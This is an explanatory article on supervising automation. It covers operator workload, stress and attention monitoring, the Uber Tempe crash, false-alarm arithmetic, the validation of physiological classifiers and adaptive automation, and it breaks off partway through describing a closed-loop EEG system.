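# Monitoring operator load and stress, and alarms based on model confidence, in the supervision of automation

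## The operator's task and the two kinds of support

An operator who supervises automation watches a machine do a job, judges whether it is doing the job properly, and steps in when it is not. Operators work in the control rooms of chemical plants, on flight decks with the autopilot engaged, and behind the wheel of experimental self-driving cars. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, examines an arrangement in which one operator remotely supervises a fleet of driverless vehicles and is contacted only when a vehicle escalates a critical situation. Policy writers call such work human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines it by the same three activities of monitoring, evaluating and intervening, and the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems.

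An operator's presence does not guarantee effective oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four conditions. The operator needs the means to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and the wish to do the job well. Exhaustion and boredom weaken that control, and a machine that gives no sign of trouble deprives the operator of knowledge.

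The classic account of why the operator's task goes badly is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which concerns process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The operator usually still has to monitor the automatic control and take over, or call someone who can, when it fails.

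Operators become less vigilant as they monitor. Citing experiments N. H. Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm with a sound is needed to detect rare abnormalities, and then asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

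Taking over is also difficult because manual skill and situation awareness, a person's current understanding of what the process is doing and where it is heading, both decay without use. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has only been monitoring must act without this feel when something has already gone wrong and the job requires someone more skilled and less loaded than usual.

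Bainbridge also pointed out that nobody can check a computer's decisions in real time when it considers more factors, and does so faster, than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This can lead to automation bias, the habit of accepting the machine's output instead of searching for information oneself. EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested scores from an AI system. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists. Automation complacency is a related failing that occurs earlier in the task, when the operator monitors too little to form a view at all. Sterz and colleagues note that turning to other tasks is a rational use of attention when the machine nearly always works, and that if nothing bad follows for a while, the operator slides into what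 psychologists call "learned carelessness".

### The Tempe crash

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A Volvo test car controlled by Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street. One operator sat at the wheel. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency.

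The operator's phone was streaming a television show. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the phone lay. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
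| 5.2 to 2.6 | Classification switches between unknown object and vehicle, then to bicycle | Looking down |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would have stopped the car in time | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision; a one-second suppression of braking begins, without an alert | Looking down until about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Eyes on the road |
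| 0.02 | Disengages | Steers left |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her tracking history, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the next lane. Uber had introduced the one-second suppression because it was concerned that false alarms could send the car into extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The human operator was the safeguard during that second.

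NTSB ruled out fatigue and impairment, and estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. It attributed the operator's distraction to automation complacency, and faulted Uber for having no effective countermeasure. The decline in vigilance that Mackworth found within half an hour explains little here, because the operator had placed the phone in the console before the drive began and was looking down for long stretches well before her attention could have worn out. The research NTSB reviewed found that people get worse at detecting failures as failures get rarer, so improving the driving system would by itself have made her task harder.

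The case also shows how an organisation can take support away from an operator. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one. A camera faced the driving seat, but supervisors rarely reviewed its recordings. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, Associated Press).

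### Workload, stress, fatigue and attention

People often confuse four operator states, but the differences matter when measuring the states or responding to them.

- **Mental workload**, or cognitive load, is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that the current tasks take up.
- **Stress** is the bodily and mental reaction to demands that a person feels as threatening or beyond their means.
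- **Fatigue** is a reduced capacity to perform after long work or too little sleep; drowsiness is the form of it that borders on sleep.
- **Attention** is the direction of mental capacity: towards the road, or towards a phone.

Each can change without the others. The Tempe operator was not fatigued, and the driving required little of her for most of the trip, but her attention was elsewhere. Stress may depend less on how complex the work is than on whether the operator can control it. Bainbridge reports a preliminary 1979 study by Ekkers and colleagues in which low stress and good health were correlated with complex processes and with processes that were easy to control. High stress was correlated with fast-moving processes and with frequent actions that operators could not make directly on the interface. These correlations come from one early study and are weak evidence about cause.

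Too much or too little work can impair an operator's supervision. An overloaded operator has no capacity left to question an output. The EDPS paper describes job advisers in Poland who had formal authority to correct an algorithm's sorting of the unemployed but who, among other obstacles, had far too many cases. When operators have too little to do, their minds can wander. Supervision is difficult because the workload can change from one extreme to the other within minutes. An operator of a remote fleet may have nothing to do and then face several vehicles at once, with each request interrupting the previous task.

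A remedy for one state can therefore make another worse. Taking tasks away from a busy operator reduces the workload, but the remaining watch is duller and situation awareness fades. Tasks added to keep a bored operator alert compete with the monitoring. Uber's tablet made record-keeping simpler, but it gave a lone operator one more reason to look away from the road. Sterz and colleagues think that holding operators to account for their decisions may make them more attentive or just more stressed. They add that an operator who must file a report after every override may decide not to override.

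Computer help can add to the operator's load. In a study by Ephrath that Bainbridge describes, operators performed worse with the aid than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Ephrath and Young found that manual control was better when there was a single thing to control, and that the autopilot was better in a complex cockpit simulator. Bainbridge inferred that aid is best used at higher workloads, which requires a way to tell when the workload is high.

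### One support for the person, one for the machine

Operator-state monitoring is the continuous estimation of an operator's workload, stress, fatigue or attention. The evidence can come from sensors on the body, from behaviour such as gaze, or from the work situation, such as the number of tasks in the queue. The response may be a warning, a rest break or adaptive automation, which takes over tasks, hands them back or changes the display according to the estimated state. As early as 1981, Rouse proposed that a computer should follow operators' eye movements to check that they were scanning their instruments properly.

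This support assumes that instruments can measure the operator's state and that a person or system can act on the measurement in time. The Tempe crash shows how tight the timing can be. After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that alerts the operator and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator has looked away from the road for several seconds. The operator's last look down began 6 seconds before impact, so a system with a three-second limit would have alerted her with 3 seconds left. Full braking had to begin with about 2 seconds left, which would have given her roughly one second to look up, understand and brake. The greater benefit would probably have come earlier in the drive. In the three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, seven of them for three seconds or more, and repeated alerts might have made her put the phone away or prompted a supervisor to call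 her.

The other kind of support monitors the automation. Many models give each output a confidence score, which estimates how likely the output is to be right. A confidence-based alarm alerts the operator when that score is below a threshold or is falling. It requires no physiological measurements of the operator, and it can direct attention to the specific case that needs it.

Alarms based on model confidence depend on the model's errors coming with low confidence. The EDPS is doubtful, because automated systems are often poorly equipped to assess the limits of their own capabilities, and even high measured uncertainty has no effect unless designers have built in a way to hand the case to a person. It still recommends confidence scores. Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits of such scores in earlier research as inconsistent. Wrong answers with high scores set off no alarm, and these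 are the errors an operator is least likely to catch unaided.

For more than two seconds, Uber's software kept changing its classification of what was in the road, which was a usable sign of trouble. The accident report describes these changes but gives no confidence scores. An alarm triggered by that instability might have sounded 3.8 seconds before impact, a little earlier than the hypothetical gaze alert and 3.6 seconds earlier than the alert the operator got. Whether anyone could have driven with such an alarm depends on how often the classification of a harmless bush or parked car wavers in the same way.

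### Hits, misses and false alarms

The standard vocabulary for that last problem comes from signal detection theory, the study of how people and instruments tell a signal from background noise. It applies to both drowsiness detectors and confidence-based alarms. In any period, a real problem is either present or absent, and the alarm either sounds or stays silent.

| | Real problem | No problem |
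|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No alert** | Miss | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of real problems that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of problem-free periods that trigger one. Sensitivity is how well the detector distinguishes periods with a problem from periods without one, though medical writers often use the word for the hit rate alone. The threshold is the amount of evidence needed to sound the alarm. Lowering it means fewer missed problems but more false alarms, and raising it has the opposite effect. Neither change affects sensitivity, so reducing both kinds of error requires a better detector.

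An operator who hears an alert wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that there is a problem behind it. This is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true. With *p* for the share of periods that contain a problem, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, it is

positive predictive value = (*p* × *h*) / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The top line counts the true alerts and the bottom line counts all alerts. Suppose that 1 period in 100 contains a problem, that the alarm detects 90% of problems, and that it sounds in 5% of the periods without one. Out of 10,000 periods, 100 contain a problem and the alarm catches 90 of them. The other 9,900 periods produce 495 false alarms. The operator therefore hears 585 alerts, and about 15% of them are true.

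With a false-alarm rate of 5%, some 85% of the alerts are false, because the 5% is a share of the quiet periods, and there are 99 quiet periods for every one with a problem. Better detection barely helps, since an alarm that caught all 100 problems would still be right only 17% of the time. Most alerts are false mainly because real problems are rare, as they are in any well-functioning automated system. An operator who finds nothing behind 17 alerts in 20 has some reason to stop hurrying. Designers who foresee this are tempted to hold the alarm back until they can be surer, as Uber did for one of the last 1.2 seconds before the collision.

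## Measuring mental load and stress, and checking the measurement

Software infers mental workload from physical quantities that sensors record, such as the voltage on the scalp or the time between heartbeats, because no instrument measures workload directly. *A Review of Physiological Measures for Mental Workload Assessment in Aviation* (Luzzani, Buraioli and colleagues, 2024) describes two alternatives to sensors on the body. Operators can rate their own workload on a questionnaire, or someone can observe what they do, for example how well they perform the main task and how much attention they have left for a second one. Researchers use questionnaires most because they are cheap and simple, but operators usually fill them in after the work, which is too late for continuous monitoring.

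### What each signal responds to

Each signal has its own speed and its own confounds, which are influences other than workload that change the reading.

| Signal | Usual change under high workload | Speed | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG (brain voltage) | Theta power rises at the front of the head, alpha power falls towards the back | Under a second for single events, several seconds for a stable power estimate | Muscles, blinks, head movement, electrical interference, drowsiness |
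| fNIRS (oxygen in the brain's blood) | More oxygenated blood behind the forehead | Lags by about 5 seconds or more | Head movement, blood flow in the scalp, breathing, strong light |
| Heart-rate variability | Falls | Half a minute to several minutes | Physical effort, breathing, speech, caffeine, time of day |
| Skin conductance | Rises | One to several seconds | Heat, deep breaths, movement, caffeine, emotion |
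| Pupil size | Widens | About a second | Light, emotion, drowsiness, caffeine |
| Blinks | Fewer during demanding visual work | Up to a minute for a stable rate | Light, dry air, fatigue, speech |
| Gaze | Narrower or less orderly scanning | Immediate for direction, longer for patterns | Display layout, the task itself, glasses |
| Voice | Higher pitch, louder or faster speech | Seconds, but only while the operator speaks | Emotion, background noise, a poor radio link |
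| Mouse and control panel | More, faster or more erratic actions | Seconds to minutes | The task, the interface, personal habits |

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Analysts separate the recording into frequency bands and calculate the power, or strength, of each. Theta waves have about 4 to 8 cycles per second and alpha waves about 8 to 12. Theta power at the front of the head tends to rise when people hold more in mind, and alpha power towards the back tends to fall when they concentrate on what they see. Theta also rises in drowsiness, so analysts cannot tell an overloaded operator from a sleepy one by a rise in theta alone.

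Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the forehead and measures how much returns, which depends on the oxygen in the blood. Active brain tissue draws in more oxygenated blood, but the blood takes several seconds to arrive, so fNIRS times sudden events less precisely than EEG. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, compared six kinds of sensor on 31 people in a flight-task simulation. EEG alone and eye tracking alone each predicted situation awareness better than fNIRS, heart, breathing or skin sensors. The EEG electrodes, which need gel, often took the longest to fit, and Smith and colleagues consider them hard to use where the operator cannot sit still.

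An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the chest. Optical sensors like those in a smartwatch detect the pulse of blood under the skin. Both can measure heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between beats. A stable value takes many beats, so the measure cannot track events that last a few seconds. Talking over a radio changes the reading because it alters breathing, which causes part of the variation. Pongsakornsathien, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Sensor Networks for Aerospace Human-Machine Systems*, add that heart-rate variability depends on the time of day. One common summary, the ratio of slow to fast variations, rises with physical as well as mental activity.

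Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands become active. The rise is a sign of arousal, the body's general readiness to act, but gives little information about the cause. A warm control room can also raise the reading for hours. Smith and colleagues checked their electrodes by asking participants to take a deep breath and hold it, which produces a response even without a task.

Pupils widen during mental effort, but they respond far more strongly to light. An operator who turns from a dark map to a white form may show a larger change in pupil size than workload would cause. Blink rate is easy to record, since even a slow, imprecise camera is enough, but Pongsakornsathien and colleagues warn that it also depends on light. Recording the eye's rapid jumps between resting points requires a fast, precise camera. Desk-mounted cameras can be more accurate than eye-tracking glasses, but may restrict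 how far operators can move their heads.

Gaze direction is the most direct evidence about attention. In Tempe, a camera could have shown that the operator was looking down, without any estimate of her workload. But gaze direction cannot show whether people notice what they are looking at. Researchers also calculate how predictably the gaze moves between parts of a display, but a pattern that is normal for one task may be a bad sign in another.

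Voice analysis requires no new sensor where operators already work over a radio. It fails when the operator is silent, and operators with too little to do are often silent. The radio link can also degrade the signal. Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues are working on voice analysis to detect fatigue in air traffic controllers. Their paper *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (2025) describes aviation radio as low in bandwidth and prone to interference, with speakers of many accents.

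Many control systems already log what operators click and press. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed such logs for 87 people, mostly chemical engineering students, who handled faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The logs gave reaction times and counts of screens opened and alarms acknowledged or silenced. The paper suggests that an operator who acknowledges many alarms may not have recognised the critical one.

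In their own results, this count depended heavily on the interface. In the scenario with a flood of alarms, participants whose system prioritised alarms acknowledged and silenced more of them than participants without that help, yet made fewer errors. Participants who also had on-screen procedures acknowledged fewer alarms. Developers who train a model on such counts would have to retrain it whenever the display changes.

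How quickly a signal responds limits which events it can reveal. Eadie (2021), in *Determining Event Times From Complex Control Room Data Using Physiological Indicators*, recorded pupil size, ECG and mouse movements while 30 people worked at a simulated air traffic control screen. Two kinds of event were long (cloud cover and a surge in traffic) and two were short (a speeding aircraft and an unresponsive one). Software searched each recording for peaks and counted an event as found if a peak followed within a set time.

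All the measures detected 75% to 95% of the longer events. Pupil measures detected 78% of the short events, ECG measures 31% and mouse measures 14%. Results varied widely between participants. For one participant, pupil size detected every event in a trial with no false detections. For another, it detected a quarter of the events, and four out of five detections were false. Eadie wanted to detect when something had happened so that software could label control-room data automatically. An event can widen an operator's pupils without overloading the operator, so these figures don't measure how reliably overload was detected.

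Combining sensors helps when their confounds differ, as when a bright screen changes pupil size and climbing stairs mainly affects heart rate. But each extra sensor takes time to fit and can fail.

### Why stress and workload are hard to separate

Stress and workload change many of the same signals because both act through the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, sweat glands and pupils. Luzzani and colleagues list high workload among the common causes of stress in aviation, along with noise, vibration and uncomfortable temperatures, and they also treat stress as altering workload. A fast pulse and damp skin may therefore mean that the operator has too much to do, is worried, or is sitting in a hot room.

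Experiments often raise stress and workload together. *Applications of Machine Learning in Assessing Cognitive Load of Uncrewed Aerial System* (2025) systematically reviews 38 studies relevant to drone operators, including some on air traffic controllers and pilots in simulators. One study used fNIRS during simulated equipment failures and found the highest workload when the right engine failed. Another classified workload from facial expressions and found the highest level in crosswind landings at night. An engine failure gives a pilot more to do but is also alarming, and facial expressions show alarm at least as readily as effort. Classifiers trained on these data may therefore be partly detecting stress.

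To separate mental load from stress, experimenters would have to vary them independently. They could compare a hard task with no consequences to an easy one under loud noise or the threat of a penalty, and check whether a classifier of mental load responds only to the hard task. Until a supplier has done this, it is safer to describe a monitor of pulse and sweat as a monitor of arousal. The distinction matters because taking tasks away from a worried operator may not remove the worry.

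Behaviour can be just as ambiguous. Operators who accept every suggestion from a machine may trust it, or they may be too busy to check. *Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness* (2025) gives this as a reason for measuring trust, workload and situation awareness separately. In the study, ten people supervised the life-support system of a simulated space habitat with an automated assistant that sometimes gave wrong advice.

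### From a signal to an estimate

Analysts begin with a baseline for each person, because resting heart rate, pupil size and skin conductance differ between people and from day to day. In the space-habitat study, participants provided a baseline before each trial by sitting still and looking at a cross on the screen for 20 seconds. Some other studies compare each reading with the person's average over the whole experiment. A live monitor cannot do this, because the session is still going on. A baseline taken at the start of a shift can be misleading if the operator has just hurried to work or drunk a coffee.

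The next step is to cut the recording into time windows. The studies in the drone review commonly use windows of 5 to 60 seconds, with neighbouring windows overlapping by 25% to 50%. Short windows catch quick changes in EEG or gaze but contain more noise, while long windows suit heart and skin signals but can hide brief peaks. With 30-second windows that overlap by 40%, a new estimate arrives every 18 seconds and covers the previous 30 seconds. Computing time adds little to this delay, as one model in the review processed two seconds of EEG in 58 milliseconds.

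After filtering out interference, analysts calculate features from each time window, such as theta power, average pupil width, the number of blinks and the variation in time between heartbeats. When there are many features and only a few dozen people, some features will match the workload labels by chance.

Smith and colleagues tested for this by randomly shuffling their situation awareness scores 50 times and rebuilding their models each time. No model built on shuffled scores predicted as well as the real ones, but about three quarters of the shuffled attempts produced a model that passed the researchers' internal check for overfitting (fitting chance patterns in one data set). Passing such a check is therefore weak evidence that a model reflects a real relationship.

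A classifier then assigns each window to a level of workload. A support vector machine draws the boundary that leaves the widest gap between classes, such as low-load and high-load windows. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. Neural networks can work on nearly raw signals, but they need more data, and the studies in the drone review had only 5 to 48 participants, most often about 23. Support vector machines performed best in eight of the studies, though the review finds no method that is best everywhere. Many of the classifiers separate only low from high workload and leave out the medium level, where an operator who has been coping may start to make mistakes.

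Developers must also choose between one model for everyone and a separate model for each operator. Individual models tend to be more accurate, but each new operator must first supply hours or days of labelled data. A compromise is to keep one model but give more weight to the features that matter most for each operator. In a drone rescue simulation covered by the review, a model adjusted this way was 87.3% to 91.2% accurate, better than the same kind of model without the adjustment.

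### Why the labels are weak

A classifier learns from windows of data that already have a workload label. Nobody can observe workload directly, so the label has to come from a substitute measure, and the classifier can at best reproduce that measure.

Many researchers label mental load by the difficulty of the task, so every window of data from a scenario with many aircraft counts as high load and every window from a quiet one as low. But the same scenario may overwhelm a beginner and bore an expert. According to the space-habitat study, workload also depends on the operator's strategy, fatigue and motivation, and software can observe task difficulty without any sensors. If the label is in effect the number of aircraft on the screen, a classifier that predicts it from brain waves gives no more information than counting the aircraft would.

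The main alternative is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Luzzani and colleagues describe it as the gold standard in research on how people work with computers. They also report several criticisms, including doubts about whether it measures workload at all, how it handles sources of stress and how well it follows changes over time. Frustration is arguably closer to stress than to workload, so a high total can reflect either.

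A questionnaire given after a task also doesn't show when the load was high. Suppose an operator completes a ten-minute scenario and rates it as highly demanding because of one bad minute. If the researchers cut the scenario into 30-second windows without overlap, all 20 windows get the label "high", although only two contain the bad minute. Asking more often would give finer labels but would interrupt the work and add to the load. People also tire of answering. Grzeszczuk and colleagues mention a two-week simulated lunar mission in which even the researchers taking part did not reliably complete short self-reports.

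Participants' answers can also mean something the researchers did not intend. In the space-habitat study, participants gave the highest possible workload rating three times after trials in which the automated assistant had been unreliable. The researchers removed these ratings from the workload analysis because they judged that the participants meant the assistant had made the task impossible, not that the mental effort had been extreme.

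Some researchers avoid both methods by using software to group similar windows of the recordings into clusters, which they then name low, medium or high load. The drone review describes these labels as more objective because they don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they are also partly circular. One study clustered heart and eye data to obtain its labels, then trained a classifier on the same kinds of data, so its reported accuracy of 91.8% mainly shows that the classifier could reproduce the clusters.

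### How the choice of test data changes the accuracy

The drone review highlights that support vector machines estimated workload with up to 90% accuracy. Across all methods, the results it describes range from 66.4% to 99.87%. The review warns against ranking the studies by these figures because the tasks, sensors and labels differ. The number of workload levels also differs, which affects how often guessing is right: half the time with two equally common levels and a fifth of the time with five.

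Part of the spread may come from how researchers chose their test data. Suppose they cut each person's recording into overlapping windows, shuffle all the windows and set aside one in five for testing. About 96% of the test windows then have at least one of their two neighbours in the training data, sharing some of the same seconds of recording. Windows that don't overlap also resemble each other if they come from the same person a minute apart. A classifier can therefore score well by matching the person or the moment, without finding a pattern that holds for workload in general. According to the review, many studies do not explain how they split their data, and readers often have to assume random shuffling.

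The review does identify studies that kept the training and test data further apart, which allows a rough comparison.

| Test data | Examples of reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| People who were not in the training data | 66.4% and 76% with EEG; 78% with eye and performance data |
| New trials or missions | 80.2% and 86% with several body signals; 87.3% to 91.2% with a model adjusted to the individual |
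| Other or unstated splits | From 76.4% with EEG to 99.87% with facial expressions |

The ranges overlap, and the studies differ in too many ways for the table to show how much the accuracy figures are inflated. The first row is still the relevant one for an employer whose staff took no part in the supplier's experiments, and its three figures are all below 80%.

Control-room data also suggest that workload classifiers are more accurate when trained for an individual operator. Amazu and colleagues cite an earlier classifier by Braarud that estimated workload from speech, alarms and control-panel activity. It was 61% accurate on crew data and about 72% accurate on average when trained for a single operator.

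Other studies predict a score on a scale and report how much of the variation in the scores their model accounts for. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average every time. In the space-habitat study, the workload model reached 0.60 on the data used to build it. When the researchers left out one participant at a time and predicted that person's ratings, the value fell to 0.46 for workload and from 0.85 to 0.74 for self-rated situation awareness. Ten participants are too few to say how large the drop would be elsewhere, but leaving participants out was the right way to test a monitor that has to work on people whose data were not used to build it.

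Smith and colleagues used a stricter measure of situation awareness. They paused the simulation, blanked the display and asked 18 yes-or-no questions about what was happening, what it meant (comprehension) and what would happen next. A single model using all six sensors reached 0.36 for the total score and 0.00 for comprehension. Combining separate predictions from each sensor raised these to 0.41 and 0.29. EEG and eye tracking alone reached 0.48 for the total score, so the other four sensors were of little use for predicting it.

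These values probably overstate how well the method works. Every participant contributed trials to both the training and the test data, so the experiment does not show how the models would perform on a new person. The researchers also smoothed the scores by averaging each one with those before and after it, so smoothed scores from adjacent trials shared two of their three components. A score in the test data could therefore be made up largely of scores that also went into the training data. The comparison with shuffled scores would not reveal this overlap, because shuffling separates adjacent scores. Smith and colleagues conclude that the signals carry real information but may not yet be useful for intervening during live operations.

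Self-rated situation awareness was easier to predict in the space-habitat study than tested situation awareness was in this one, even though the self-ratings came from people the model had not been trained on. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose. Bodily signals may be a better guide to how well operators think they understand a situation than to how well they actually do. If so, a monitor could miss operators who wrongly believe they understand the situation.

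### From the laboratory to the workplace

McGuire and Moshfeghi (2025), in *On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment*, tested a laboratory method in flight. Nine commercial pilots used a tablet to track convoys from radio messages, classify targets and acknowledge warnings within five seconds. They did this first on the ground, then in level flight, and then in a spiral at twice normal gravity, while someone else flew the aircraft. Software classified one-second windows of physiological signals by whether the pilot had made an error.

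| Signal | On the ground | In flight | In flight, on a pilot left out of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | 89.2% | 87.8% | 86.8% |
| Eye tracking (four pilots) | 83.3% | 82.5% | 81.6% |

The decline is small, and the EEG results are encouraging given the vibration and electrical interference in a light aircraft. The study provides less evidence about transfer from one job to another, because the pilots did the same tablet task throughout and did not have to fly. The small gap between known and new pilots is also hard to interpret, because the authors write that they kept participants separate in the ordinary test too, which would mean that both columns of flight results describe new people. When they trained a classifier for each pilot, EEG accuracy ranged from 72% to 92%, so the monitor can work badly for one operator even when average accuracy is 88%.

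The classifier recognised errors after they had happened. This is much easier than recognising the state that leads to an error, because the brain produces a characteristic response within about half a second of a mistake. The drone review describes an attempt to use a neural network to recognise the moments before an error. The reported F1 score, which combines the hit rate and the positive predictive value and has a maximum of 1, was 0.61 on a public set of EEG recordings and 0.58 on recordings from pilots.

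ECG classified errors with about 51% accuracy, no better than chance. McGuire and Moshfeghi suspect that the physical demands of flight masked the mental signal. But the pooled result for the ground and flight tests is also close to chance, so flight cannot be the whole explanation. A more likely explanation is that a one-second window contains only one or two heartbeats. The researchers also tried windows of 5 to 10 seconds, but these are still short for measuring heart-rate variability. ECG may still be useful for detecting slower changes, such as a gradual build-up of workload.

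Five of the nine pilots supplied no eye-tracking data because they needed prescription glasses in flight. Smith and colleagues accepted only people who could read the screen without glasses, and the space-habitat study also excluded people who needed them. Participants in both studies were also young, with an average age of about 25. Employers cannot select operators this way, and the accuracy figures leave out any minutes or people for which a sensor recorded no data.

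Some evidence supports using simulators as a substitute for the workplace. One study in the drone review found no significant differences between simulated and real operations in important behavioural and bodily measures. A few studies recorded air traffic controllers during actual work, and the review describes their results as more variable but more realistic.

Grzeszczuk and colleagues propose bringing monitoring systems into the workplace in four stages. Developers would test the system first on volunteers playing a computer game, then in a simplified professional simulator, then in a full simulator, and finally on the job. At each stage they would drop the sensors that proved unnecessary. The paper presents no data, but its stages are a useful way to classify a supplier's evidence. Most of the accuracy figures in this field come from the two simulator stages.

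### What a good classifier would do in one shift

Researchers often train and test classifiers on equal numbers of normal and abnormal windows, as McGuire and Moshfeghi did, but overload is much rarer in a well-run control room. In a hypothetical eight-hour shift divided into 480 one-minute windows, the operator is overloaded in 2% of them, or about ten minutes. The classifier detects 85% of the overloaded minutes and correctly raises no alarm in 90% of the others, a rate called its specificity.

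The classifier then detects about 8 of the 10 overloaded minutes, but it also reports overload in about 47 of the other 470. Only about 15% of the shift's 55 detections are correct, and a false one occurs about every ten minutes. For half of the detections to be correct at the same hit rate, the specificity would have to exceed 98%.

The classifier's accuracy in this example is 90%, about the same as the drone review's headline figure. But a device that never reported overload would be right in 98% of the windows. Accuracy is therefore close to useless for judging a monitor of a rare state.

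One remedy is to wait for two detections in a row. If errors in successive windows were independent, this would cut the false detections from 47 to about 5. In practice, a warm room, a cup of coffee or a loose electrode distorts many windows in a row, so more than 5 would remain. Waiting would also delay detection by a minute, and the monitor would miss some overload it would otherwise catch.

The drone review argues that for adaptive training it is "better to over-alert than to overlook". That is reasonable in a training simulator, because a false detection only makes the exercise too easy for a while. In a control room, 47 false detections in a shift could mean 47 needless interruptions or changes to the operator's tasks. Before installing such a monitor, an employer should ask the supplier how many false detections it produces per shift. The supplier should base the answer on complete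 shifts worked by operators who were not in the training data, including those who wear glasses, and state how much of the time the sensors gave no usable signal.

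## Responding when the operator is overloaded, stressed or drowsy

How accurate a monitor has to be depends on what happens after it detects something. The hypothetical shift at the end of the last section contained 47 false detections of overload. Operators could tolerate that many if each one only cleared some clutter from a screen, but they would soon switch the monitor off if each one summoned a colleague.

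### Six responses and the cost of a wrong estimate

The table lists six responses, from the least intrusive to the most. The times are rough because they depend on the workplace.

| Response | Time before it helps | Harm if the operator was coping |
|---|---|---|
| Inform the operator | Seconds, if the operator is free to act | An interruption, and less attention to the next message |
| Simplify the display | Seconds | Hides something the operator was using |
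| Hold back minor messages | Seconds to minutes | Delays a message that turns out to matter |
| Shift tasks to the automation | Seconds to hand over, often minutes to take back | The operator loses track of the process |
| Call a colleague | Minutes, including the briefing | Leaves another job short of staff |
| Change the shift plan | Days to weeks | Disrupts the sleep and income of people who were not tired |

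If the monitor misses an overload, none of these responses happens, so a workplace still needs the staffing and safeguards it would have without a monitor.

A message is easy to send, but the operator still has to deal with the problem. Messages suit drowsiness better than overload. People are poor at predicting when they will fall asleep, and a driver who gets a warning can pull over. An air traffic controller with too many aircraft usually knows it already, cannot make the aircraft stop, and now has another message to read. Telling worried operators that they look stressed could also add to their worry.

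Changing the display requires less of the operator. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) describes four changes to a radar screen that came out of discussions with senior controllers and design specialists. At high workload, the screen shows only aircraft that are in the controller's sector or will cross it, and only critical alarms. It also highlights the aircraft that is calling on the radio, and uses a shrinking box instead of a blinking colour to mark a possible collision.

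The first two changes remove information, so a false detection would hide traffic from a controller who has time to watch it. Messages that the software holds back also pile up, and they can create a second peak in workload if they all arrive when the work slackens. Highlighting the caller and making a collision warning clearer are very unlikely to do harm at any workload.

Adaptive automation can make part of a task easier or take over all of it. Taking over gives more relief, but a false detection then does harm even after it ends, because the operator has to find out what the automation has done before taking the task back. Taking over may also be the wrong remedy for stress. The early study that Bainbridge cites linked stress to a lack of direct control, and software that takes tasks away without the operator's consent reduces control further.

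A colleague called in to help can bring judgement that the automation lacks, but arrives without a feel for the process. Bainbridge's plant operators came in early to acquire it. The 2025 flight-simulator study *Always in (partner) action* suggests that working with a partner can improve performance, but only when the operator is in a suitable mental state. It also points out that most adaptive systems track a single operator. Software that calls for help would need to check whether the colleague has capacity to spare.

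### The closed loop, step by step

When software chooses the response, the monitor and the response form a closed loop, because the response changes the operator's work and therefore their state, which the monitor then measures. *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* (Planke, Lim and colleagues, 2020) describes such a loop for one person who controls several drones. If workload rises above or falls below set limits, the software changes the level of automation, the order of tasks, the display or the way alerts appear. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the response counteracts the change, as a thermostat does with temperature.

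Planke and colleagues recorded EEG and eye movements from five aerospace students during a simulated search for wildfires. The two signals combined had an average correlation of 0.73 with an index calculated from the mission data. The simulation did not respond to these signals, so the study tested only the measurement of the operator's state.

Aricò and colleagues did close the loop, in four steps.

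1. The software estimates workload. Eight times a second it takes the latest two seconds of EEG, discards them if movement has spoiled the signal, and turns theta and alpha power into a single index. It then averages the index over 30 seconds.
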